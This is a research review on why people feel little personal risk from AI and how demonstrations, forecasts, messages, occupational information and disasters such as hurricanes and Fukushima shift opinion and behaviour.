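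The public also revised its views less than superforecasters and experts did. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, to 7.89, by 0.20 among experts, to 8.06, and by only 0.07 among the public, to 7.25.

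A wrong date can make someone believe she has no personal stake at all. If the hygienist plans to retire in 2035 and expects AI to change her clinic in 2037, she will conclude that the change won't affect her job. If it comes in 2030, she will work through five years of it. She can make this mistake even if she pictures the change vividly and feels it as close.

A demonstration shows what AI can do today but not how fast it is improving. If viewers feel little is at stake because they expect slow progress, it should help to show them the same task done by last year's system and this year's, even if the task has nothing to do with their jobs. Showing a system at work in their own workplace, such as a clinic, would help less.

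Expecting slow progress can't explain everything, because forecasts for software tasks don't apply to dentistry. The experts gave 2050 as their median year for AI that outdoes top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost, assuming it comes this century, but much of the hygienist's work is physical. Slower forecasts may help explain why people don't feel at risk themselves, but they haven't made the public hopeful about the country. Forty-two percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts.

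### What campaigners found when they tested messages

Trippenbach and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a paper for the Seismic Foundation. They are campaigners who want the public to demand AI regulation, so they have a stake in which messages work. They argue that people don't respond to warnings about extinction because they avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with things unconnected to their own experience. They admit that they inferred this from studies of other subjects and have no direct evidence that it happens with AI.

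In October 2025, a survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, to find out what might move people instead. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst overall.

The test ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the extinction messages had no effect. The result from Hoes and Gilardi suggests that such messages do raise concern about catastrophe, which is hard to explain if people shut out anything that reminds them of death. Three messages are too few to represent a theme. The mental health messages scored poorly because of one line about an AI therapist, and averaged zero without it. The researchers recorded what people found compelling but didn't check whether anyone signed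 a petition.

Their data also suggest that people can act without feeling personally at risk. They surveyed people in five countries and identified groups that were concerned about AI and likely to take civic action. One group, the "World Guardians", thought their own jobs less vulnerable to AI but were almost twice as likely as others to worry that it would make life harder for future generations. These people vote and sign petitions in large numbers. Campaigners who made AI feel more personal to this group might be addressing something that wasn't keeping them from acting.

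## What happens when people watch or use capable AI?

In a British experiment, people who used ChatGPT for part of a half-hour survey liked AI more afterwards but were no more afraid for their own jobs. In other experiments, general warnings about AI made people want their government to act but did little to make them feel personally at risk. Telling people about their own occupation made them slightly more concerned about their working future. Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, when AI was much weaker, and newer surveys suggest that the heaviest users fear for their jobs.

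### Half an hour with ChatGPT

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) expected first-hand use to frighten people. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts for a survey that took about 28 minutes. It included three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They asked a random 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Most participants did similar tasks at work at least sometimes, so they could easily have seen the tool as a rival.

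Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that the ChatGPT group would be more afraid of losing their jobs, more negative about AI and more supportive of social programmes. Only the prediction about social programmes held. People who had used ChatGPT were no more likely to expect to lose their job within five years to a machine or to a person with better technical skills. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for people like themselves and as having more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on some forms of it.

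Nearly everyone who used ChatGPT found it useful, so disappointment with the tool doesn't explain the lack of fear. Haslberger and colleagues think people saw that AI could help them but didn't consider that it might replace them. Someone who gets help with an email learns that she can write emails faster, but not whether her employer will then need fewer people to write them.

The averages may also hide opposite reactions. Among people without a university degree, 14 percent of those who used ChatGPT feared losing their job to someone with better technical skills, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't use it. Among graduates, the share was slightly lower in the ChatGPT group. This difference between graduates and non-graduates could be due to chance, because the researchers compared several subgroups. The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects. About 10 percent of people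 feared losing their job, and a rise to 13 percent would probably have gone unnoticed.

The clearest change in policy views was greater support for government-provided training. Support for guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits also rose, but the evidence is weaker. The journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), claims an effect only on "activating" policies, which help people to work or retrain.

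They suggest that using AI made people concerned for others who might lose out, but they formed this explanation after registering their predictions and did not ask people whether AI would harm other workers. A simpler possibility is that people who had just found a useful tool wanted training in it for themselves.

In another experiment from the same period, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, and gave a random half of them access to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group finished about 40 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 18 percent better, according to results published in *Science* in 2023. According to the working paper, using ChatGPT raised both concern and excitement about automation. Two weeks later, people in that group were about twice as likely as the others to say they were using ChatGPT in their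 real jobs. So the experience changed behaviour, but it led people to adopt AI rather than to protect themselves from it.

### Longer use of stronger systems

The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that the British results reflect the AI of mid-2023, and that perceived personal risk may rise as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more. Haslberger has designed a follow-up with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Haslberger's conference abstract, *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, describes two kinds of video, each with a positive and a negative version. One presents experts' predictions about AI's effects on the economy, and the other simulates an encounter with AI as a "coworker" or "competitor". This would show whether personal encounters affect people differently from expert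 forecasts, but the abstract gives only the design and hypotheses.

Surveys are the best indication so far of how stronger AI systems affect people's fears. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 25,100 American workers, conducted in six rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. Later rounds asked respondents for the percentage chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent, with 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who didn't. But 53 percent of non-users and 40 percent of users put their own chance below 5 percent.

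Fear of job loss also increased with hours of use. Among people of similar age, education and background in the same broad occupational group, those who used AI for ten more hours a week rated their chance of losing their job 3.2 points higher on average. If use caused the fear and the relationship were linear, half an hour a week would add only 0.16 points, which is too little for a short experiment to detect.

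Fear also varied with what people used AI for. The more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology, while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing and critical thinking. Nearly half of the less fearful group used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful group. The three British tasks mostly resembled the less fearful group's uses, so Haslberger and colleagues may have shown people the uses in which AI seems most like an assistant.

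None of this proves that using AI frightens people. As with Ford's data, heavy users may have jobs more exposed to AI, and workers who are already worried may use AI more to keep up. The fear may also be premature, since Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job vacancies or job losses in exposed occupations.

Ford described three possibilities for how using AI affects the self–society gap. Use could make the risk feel real, give people reasons to think AI can't do their job, or make no difference because people always feel safer than others. Both his comparison of heavy and light users and the newer American surveys support the first possibility. The British experiment found no average change, but it tested a single short session, while the surveys cover people who use AI week after week.

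### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

If people feel safe because they expect change to come late, hearing an earlier date should worry them. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults, as described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace human workers in professions such as software engineering, law, teaching and nursing. Each group saw a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policy.

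According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, people who had read any forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than those who had read none, but their policy preferences were the same. Similarly, in the climate experiments, making a threat feel closer usually did not change policy views.

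Taken individually, only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. That date should have been the most reassuring, since a worker who was 40 when she took the survey will be 76 by then. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more believable. A reader who finds a forecast for 2026 absurd may dismiss the whole text, including the claim that AI could do her job at all. She has less reason to object to 2060, and may then wonder whether AI could do her job sooner.

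Chance could also explain the result for 2060. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. If every forecast raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation, each forecast group would have had only about a 42 percent chance of differing significantly from the group without a forecast, so it wouldn't be surprising if just one of the three did. Combining the three groups would have raised the chance to about 57 percent, which fits the small effect that Menon and Zhang found when they did so. The result for 2060 is therefore weak evidence that distant forecasts frighten people more than near ones.

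Few workers in Dixon's survey had lost a job to AI, which suggests that people who doubted the forecast for 2026 were largely right about jobs. But AI has improved a great deal since March 2024, and a forecast of a few years might sound more plausible now.

### Headlines and political speeches

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some British. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

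The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that rise was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The researchers found no consistent fall in concern about present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people were much more worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about future catastrophe.

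These ratings concern what AI could do to the world, so they don't tell us whether anyone felt personally threatened.

In October and early November 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about their policy views and personal risk (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Participants read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, or no statement. Of those who read none, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

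But none of the statements significantly changed people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job to automation or AI within five years. If anything, the statements made people slightly more optimistic about their own prospects. This is what the impersonal impact hypothesis predicts.

The pessimistic statement made people mention job losses more often as a reason to intervene, mainly among those who had started out optimistic. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg also found that reactions to information about automation depended on people's prior beliefs, and that the information had opposite effects on different people's policy demands. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when people have changed their minds.

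When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they no longer found differences in policy views between the groups. A sample of that size had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the pessimistic statement's full original effect, so the effect had probably shrunk, though it may not have vanished. In the meantime, Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government may also have affected people's views.

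Almost 43 percent of people said they intended to sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3 percent signed it on Change.org when given the chance. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want action from politicians, but no more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points.

### Information about one's own occupation

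The messages about AI in general left people to work out what AI meant for their own jobs. In a German survey from May and June 2022, Lergetporer and colleagues told workers what share of the core tasks in their occupation machines could do. This information raised workers' concern about their working future by about 0.1 standard deviations and made them more likely to expect changes in their work.

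Workers in highly automatable occupations also became 4.6 percentage points more likely to say they would take further training, up from 37.6 percent, while workers in less automatable occupations barely changed their plans. But people who received the information about risk requested details about training programmes and funding at the same rate as everyone else. They already knew that training was useful, and they blamed a lack of money, time and employer support for not doing it, which information about risk doesn't change.

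Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, ran a similar experiment with 4,284 American workers and jobseekers. On average, participants thought they had a 35 percent chance of losing their job, or not finding one, because of automation within ten years. The researchers then gave half of them a figure for their occupation, telling some that it came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in similar jobs. Both versions actually used the average fear that workers in that occupation had expressed in a 2020 survey, so the figure reflected workers' fears rather than what machines could do.

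People who learned that the figure was higher than their own estimate wanted more government support. If it was at least 50 points higher, they wanted average income tax to be 4 points higher and a universal basic income more than twice as large. They were also more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. The Americans may have sought protection rather than new skills because they had learned that they might lose their jobs altogether, whereas the German workers had learned that machines could do parts of their work, which may be a better reason to learn new skills.

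Bad news had much more effect than good news in the American experiment. The dental hygienist might not be much reassured to learn that her job was safer than she thought, but her nephew the programmer might react strongly to a high estimate of the risk to his. Telling everyone the risk to their own occupation could therefore raise total concern even if their estimates had been right on average.

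Watching AI do one's own work is more direct than seeing a number. In a 2025 experiment described by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task each worker performed most often. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. Battiston and colleagues contrast this with their own results, which they attribute to concern for society rather than for oneself. This suggests that a capability demonstration does engage viewers' self-interest when it shows their own work.

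Researchers are now running more personalised experiments. Aghion (2026), in *AI Survey France*, registered a plan in April to show people an infographic about which tasks in their own occupation AI could automate, help with or simplify. The researchers will then measure people's beliefs, well-being, trust and policy views. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about their own automation risk and measures their economic anxiety and policy support. Neither summary includes results. Researchers could also combine this information with personalised stories, which Ashkinaze and colleagues found made distant risks feel closer.

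### Managers who decide whether to use AI

People may respond more strongly when they control what happens next. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2026), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed about 2,000 British and American managers one of three two-minute videos in November 2025. One video summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and a control gave neutral facts about AI companies.

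Over 70 percent of the managers already felt positive about AI, and only 13 percent expected it mainly to displace workers. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers already believed its message, but it made some managers with little experience of AI keener to promote AI. The displacement video reduced managers' willingness to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It also lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations, so they weren't simply planning to keep people instead of using AI.

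Managers stated these intentions right after watching a video, and the intentions may fade as quickly as the policy views did in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. Merritt and colleagues didn't test whether the managers felt their own jobs were in danger. Still, a manager can decide not to buy an AI system, whereas a hygienist can do little about AI in general. If managers slow AI adoption after learning about job losses, their employees may be safer than the evidence of those losses suggests.

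### Which exposure changes which outcome?

The table sets these results against the four outcomes that a demonstration might change. A dash means there is no result to report.

| Exposure | Concern for society | Perceived personal risk | Support for policy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using ChatGPT on short tasks | Fell | No average change | More support for training, less for limits on AI | More use of ChatGPT at work |
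| Forecasts with a date | Not separated from personal worry | Slightly more worry about job loss | No change | – |
| Headlines about catastrophe | Rose | – | – | – |
| A politician's pessimistic statement | More mentions of job losses | No change | More demand for action, gone about two months later | No more willing to sign a petition |
| Information about one's own occupation | – | Slightly more concern | More support for taxes and basic income | Training or union plans changed, but not requests for training information |
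| A video about displacement, shown to managers | Saw more risks in AI | – | – | Plans for AI and staffing fell |

Even where an experiment affected personal concern, the effect was small. The German effect was 0.1 standard deviations, which means that a random worker who had received the information would be more concerned than one who hadn't in only about 53 of 100 comparisons. The managers' intentions changed by several times as much, but this comparison is rough because the experiments involved different people and questions.

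The behaviour column also has the weakest evidence. Most of the entries are plans, and the petition experiment showed that few plans turn into action. None of these experiments gave people several weeks with an AI agent that could do a day of their work, so they may greatly understate the effect of the systems available now. They also don't show whether such an agent would make people feel threatened or just more productive.

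### When one's own field is the demonstration

In 2026, mathematicians are an example of people seeing AI do their own kind of work. AI systems now prove new theorems, which is the central activity of mathematical research. Several of the six beliefs that connect an impressive feat to a personal stake are therefore easy for a mathematician to form. She can check whether a proof is correct, so she needn't trust a company's video. She doesn't have to guess whether the skill carries over from another field, and she or her colleagues can use the same kind of system.

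That should make mathematicians feel personally affected sooner than most people, and mathematics was among the uses of AI associated with higher fear in the surveys by Hartley and colleagues. But this evidence is indirect, because respondents picked "mathematics" from a list of 35 tasks, so the group includes people who do calculations in ordinary jobs. Research mathematicians are also unusually good at judging AI's output in their field, and some have very secure jobs, so we can't infer from their reactions how a hygienist or a call-centre worker would feel in the same position.

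A mathematician's estimate of her personal risk from AI depends on which loss she is asked about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks it 95 percent likely that AI can do her research and, if it can, 95 percent likely that people in her field will use it that way. If they do, she sees a 20 percent chance of losing her job, because her university also needs her to teach, and a 70 percent chance of losing the part of the work she loves. Her overall risk is then about 18 percent for the job and 63 percent for the work she loves. A pollster who asks only whether AI will make her job obsolete would record her as fairly safe.

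## Do disasters and near misses change minds where information does not?

Disasters do change minds, but usually only a little and for a few weeks or months. The change is larger and lasts longer among people who could easily be hit again. Near misses can make people less careful. An accident can change opinion around the world without changing the law in most countries, as Fukushima did in 2011.

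### Why rare dangers don't feel dangerous

People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a leaflet giving the odds of a side effect, or by taking the risk and seeing what happens. In the card experiment Weber described, the two ways of learning led most people to opposite choices. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues investigated why in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The rest saw two buttons on a screen that each gave a random payoff when pressed, and could try both as often as they liked before choosing one for real money.

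In one choice, students could take a sure 3 points or an 80 percent chance of 4 points. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 88 percent of those who pressed the buttons. The readers seem to have worried about the one-in-five chance of getting nothing, which the button-pressers seem to have hardly noticed. The button-pressers were also less drawn to rare prizes. When offered a sure 3 points or a 10 percent chance of 32, only 20 percent of them took the gamble, compared with 48 percent of readers.

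One cause was that the students stopped early, typically after about seven presses of each button. As a result, 18 of the 25 students who tried the 32-point gamble never saw the 32 points come up. The other cause was that recent results influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75 percent of final choices, and the first half only 59 percent. A rare event has usually not happened lately, so it can lose influence even over people who have seen it.

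Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later pooled more than 70,000 such choices. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but part of it remained even without them. Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, report a smaller average gap than in the first experiment, at 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and 7 when both were risky.

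A lifetime of experience may be too small a sample to reveal very rare harms. If a vaccine causes a seizure in 2 children out of 10,000, a doctor would have to vaccinate about 23,000 children to be 99 percent sure of seeing one. Years without a disaster can also make warnings less persuasive. Nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite dire forecasts from volcanologists and cash offers to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have never lived through an eruption.

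Weber argues that people worry too little about unlikely dangers most of the time and too much just after one strikes. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of drivers, who are much less likely to speed in the two months after a severe collision but return to their old habits as they make more safe journeys. Communities can do the same more slowly. In a study of nearly 1,300 settlements that had suffered major floods, people moved to safer ground but moved back towards the river by the second generation.

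Only the people a disaster hits experience it, while everyone else hears a description. Hertwig and Wulff leave open how far watching other people's misfortune works like experiencing one's own. Studies of extreme weather are useful here because researchers can often tell who was in its path.

### What a heat wave or a hurricane does to opinion

The political scientists Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin matched five national surveys of Americans from 2006 to 2008 with the weather where each respondent lived. PsyPost's *Local weather patterns affect beliefs about global warming* (2012) reports that for every 3°F above normal in the previous week, people were one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence that the Earth was warming. A heat wave, defined as at least seven days that were 10°F or more above normal, raised the share who said so by 5.0 to 5.9 points. But people interviewed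 12 or more days after a heat wave held the same views as people who hadn't had one. In *Why are we more divided than ever on climate change?* (2015), Mullin says the effect of ordinary warm spells wore off even faster, typically after about a week.

Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016), in *Extreme weather events and climate change concern*, matched surveys from 2010 to 2012 with government records of storms, heat, droughts and floods, and found a modest link between these events and concern about climate change. In a article for The Conversation, *Will extreme weather events get Americans to act on climate change?*, they report that someone who had lived through about twice the average number of events was only about 1 percent more concerned, while Democrats and Republicans differed by about 20 percent. Events more than three months in the past usually made no difference.

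Both studies compared different people, who may have differed in other ways. In *Experiencing a Severe Weather Event Increases Concern About Climate Change*, Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz (2019) surveyed the same Floridians twice, first as Hurricane Irma approached in September 2017 and again between 20 and 28 September, after it had struck. Of the 122 people in the final sample, 83 percent said the hurricane had come very or extremely close to them.

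Their negative emotions about climate change rose from 4.28 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.30). Their willingness to pay higher taxes for the environment rose from 3.02 to 3.21 on a five-point scale (d = 0.24), but they were no more willing to accept a lower standard of living. Their sense of personal responsibility and their view of how dangerous climate change is didn't clearly change. They became slightly less inclined to put the environment ahead of human progress, perhaps because people with damaged homes put rebuilding first.

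These changes are small for a hurricane. The first survey may have missed some of the effect, because people knew that Irma was coming and may already have been worried. But the study had no comparison group outside Florida, so news coverage could account for part of the change. The researchers also tested many outcomes, and several differences only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

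Being hit by a disaster raises concern more than hearing about one, though less than one might expect. After the British floods of 2013 and 2014, 46 percent of the people most affected said their concern about climate change had increased, compared with 26 percent of a national sample, according to Climate Outreach's *Are extreme weather events enough to shift people's opinions*.

A newer study, Gazmararian and Milner's *Experience and self-interest*, found effects that lasted much longer, but only among people in places that economic models expect climate change to damage badly. It used a survey that asked the same 9,500 Americans for their views in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Extreme heat raised support for climate policy by 2 percentage points and wildfires by 4, and the change persisted for up to two years. In a survey of 148,712 people in 137 countries, heat and other climate shocks also made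 people more likely to name climate change as a top risk in their daily lives, but again only in the most vulnerable places.

| Event | Change | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Heat wave (Egan and Mullin) | 5.0 to 5.9 points more people saw evidence of warming | Under 12 days |
| Twice the usual number of extreme events (Konisky and colleagues) | About 1 percent more concern | Up to three months |
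| Hurricane Irma (Bergquist and colleagues) | Negative emotions up by 0.22 on a seven-point scale | Not measured beyond about two weeks |
| Extreme heat (Gazmararian and Milner) | 2 points more support for climate policy, only in vulnerable places | Up to two years |
| Wildfire (Gazmararian and Milner) | 4 points more support for climate policy, only in vulnerable places | Up to two years |

The table doesn't show that heat affects policy views for longer than it affects beliefs, because the studies measured different things in different ways. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 studies of this kind. Many found no effect, and differences in method made it hard to say why the results conflicted.

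Gazmararian and Milner offer a plausible explanation for some of the conflict. People know roughly whether they live somewhere at risk, so residents of a dry valley learn more about their own future from a fire than residents of a cool region learn from an unusually hot week. This resembles the experiments in which people reacted to information about their own occupation. It would also explain why most disasters barely change national poll results. If a fire raises support by 5 points among a tenth of the population and changes nobody else's mind, the national figure rises by half a point, which an ordinary poll can't detect.

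### An event teaches what people think caused it

A flood can change someone's mind about climate change only if she thinks the two are connected. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that climate change is making the weather in her region more dangerous. If she believes this would make such a flood twice as likely, the flood should raise her belief to 67 percent. If she believes the flood was equally likely either way, because the council forgot to clear the drains, her belief should stay at 50 percent, however much damage the flood did.

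The calculation also shows why people who have made up their minds move less, even if they aren't stubborn. With the same two-to-one evidence, a sceptic who started at 10 percent would go to 18, and a believer who started at 90 would go to 95.

Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, compared how living with extreme weather and blaming it on climate change affect support for climate policy. They asked 71,922 people in 68 countries how much they thought climate change had worsened droughts, heat waves, wildfires, heavy rain, floods and storms in their country, and how much they supported five climate policies, including fuel taxes and protection for forests. They also estimated what share of each country's population seven kinds of extreme weather had hit over the past few decades.

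People who blamed climate change more for extreme weather supported climate policy more. For five of the seven kinds of weather, the size of the exposed population made no detectable difference to support. People in countries with more exposure to wildfires were more supportive, and people in countries with more exposure to heavy rain were less supportive, but both differences disappeared in further checks that accounted for a country's land area and general belief in climate change.

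Comparing the effects of attribution and exposure isn't quite fair, because the researchers measured attribution person by person but exposure only by country, so they couldn't tell whether any particular respondent had been through a flood. Support for climate policy may also lead to attribution, since someone who already supports it has a reason to blame climate change for storms. For droughts, floods and wildfires, exposure was linked to support mainly among people who didn't put much blame on climate change, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Those who did blame it were already supportive, so they had less room to change.

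Cologna and colleagues cite British research in which being flooded made people feel more threatened by climate change only if they blamed climate change for the flood. Bergquist and colleagues mention a study of the 1986 flood in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in which people who thought the flood had been preventable were more likely to join campaigns about it. People seem more likely to act when they blame a disaster on something they can change, which would fit Witte's account of fear and efficacy.

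People rarely work out causes alone. Cologna and colleagues suggest that heavy rain does little to raise support for climate policy partly because news reports seldom connect such rain to climate change. The Floridians in Bergquist's study became slightly more certain after Hurricane Irma that global warming had caused it (their average rating rose from 3.41 to 3.61 out of 5). Some of that certainty probably came from news coverage, since living through a hurricane doesn't show people what caused it.

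The cause of a failure should be at least as open to dispute when software is involved. If the dental hygienist's clinic lost a week of appointments to a faulty AI system, she could blame AI in general, one careless supplier, or the colleague who set it up. Only the first explanation would have much bearing on her own future with AI.

### When nothing happened in the end

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that near misses often make people less cautious, even though they reveal the danger. People who knew of earlier near misses judged the risk of a hurricane to be lower and were less inclined to protect themselves. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional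 risk experts and the general public responded this way.

People's reactions depended on how they understood their escape. Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* describes later experiments by the same three researchers. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more care. Small details could change how people saw it. In a related hurricane experiment, participants who learned of an earlier near miss that had done no damage were less likely to take precautions than participants who weren't told of one. The near miss didn't have this effect if the story included a vivid reminder of what could have gone wrong.

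It is reasonable to be somewhat less afraid of a hazard after escaping it. Suppose a woman doesn't know whether her house is sturdy, with a 5 percent chance of serious damage in a hurricane, or flimsy, with a 30 percent chance, and thinks the two equally likely. Her overall risk is 17.5 percent. If the house comes through one hurricane unharmed, it is a little more likely to be sturdy, and her risk in the next one falls by less than two points, to 15.6 percent. But if the storm turned away before it reached her, she has learned nothing about her house, and it would be a mistake to lower her estimate.

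Organisations make this mistake too. Foam insulation had broken off and struck space shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA's managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

Most of the near-miss experiments used imaginary hurricanes, and real ones have given more mixed results. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dillon notes that when Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that year, researchers found no sign that the false alarm had made people ignore the new warning. People under a real evacuation order may think about the danger more carefully than people filling in a questionnaire. Or the order itself may remind them how bad the storm could be.

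### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Unlike a storm, the accident clearly involved a particular technology, and people around the world heard about it within hours.

Opinion of nuclear power changed almost everywhere after the accident. In the following weeks, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries for their current view and the view they had held before. Support had fallen from 57 to 49 percent, and opposition had risen from 32 to 43 percent. In Japan, support had fallen from 62 to 39 percent. The earlier figures rely on people's memories of their opinions, which they may have misreported.

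How long the change lasted depended on where people lived. Gallup found that 57 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy both a few days before the accident and a year later. Wouter Poortinga and colleagues compared surveys from before and after the accident and found that British attitudes had hardly changed, while the Japanese had lost trust in nuclear safety and its regulators. In Japan the effect lasted over a decade. Supporters of restarting the country's idle reactors did not outnumber opponents in the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*'s polls until February 2023, when energy prices were high.

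Germany reacted strongly despite its distance from Japan. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down, and on 30 June parliament voted to close all the others by the end of 2022. Merkel, a trained physicist who had supported nuclear power, said the accident had changed her mind because it had happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan. Attribution mattered here too. Someone who blamed the tsunami or Japanese regulators could conclude that German reactors were safe, but Merkel's explanation applied to reactors everywhere.

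But Merkel's change of mind can't be the whole explanation, because the French and the British had the same information and kept their plants. Germany also had political conditions that they lacked. Its anti-nuclear movement dated from the 1970s and had produced a strong Green party. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel had weakened it a few months before the accident by letting the reactors run longer. Sixteen days after the tsunami, the Greens ended almost six decades of Christian Democratic rule in an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear plants. The British government asked its chief nuclear inspector for a review, which found no reason to abandon plans for new plants.

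Switzerland also decided not to replace its reactors, and Italians voted by a huge majority against building any. In Japan itself, most people now opposed nuclear power, yet in December 2012 voters elected a government that wanted to restart the reactors, presumably because they cared more about other issues. Jain's voters similarly feared extinction from AI but ranked it below the cost of living.

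The German decision may also have calmed the worry that helped bring it about. Jan Goebel and colleagues, who compared survey data from Germany, Switzerland and Britain, found that environmental concern rose among Germans after the accident and fell again after the government acted, particularly among people who lived near the oldest reactors. So concern sometimes fades because people think someone has dealt with the problem, not because they have forgotten it.

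### When attention becomes law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters lead to new laws while others only get news coverage. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. He called such events "potential" because many of them don't hold people's attention for long. The definition also keeps the theory from being circular. If only events that led to new laws counted as focusing events, the claim that focusing events lead to new laws would be trivially true.

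The definition can include near misses, since an event can qualify by revealing a possible harm. But the near-miss experiments suggest that these events change minds only if someone explains how close the disaster came to happening.

Birkland argued that a disaster's effect depends largely on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989. Environmental groups then had a company to blame, pictures of dying seabirds and bills already debated for years, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Hurricanes do far more damage, but in Birkland's account nobody campaigns against them as people do against oil companies, and after a storm Congress mostly discusses relief payments. Earthquakes fall between the two, since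 seismologists and engineers have pressed for safer buildings and research money.

Nuclear accidents are different again, because supporters and opponents of nuclear power are both organised. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, opponents gained attention and the industry defended itself just as energetically. The accident led to stricter safety rules, but not to a law against nuclear power.

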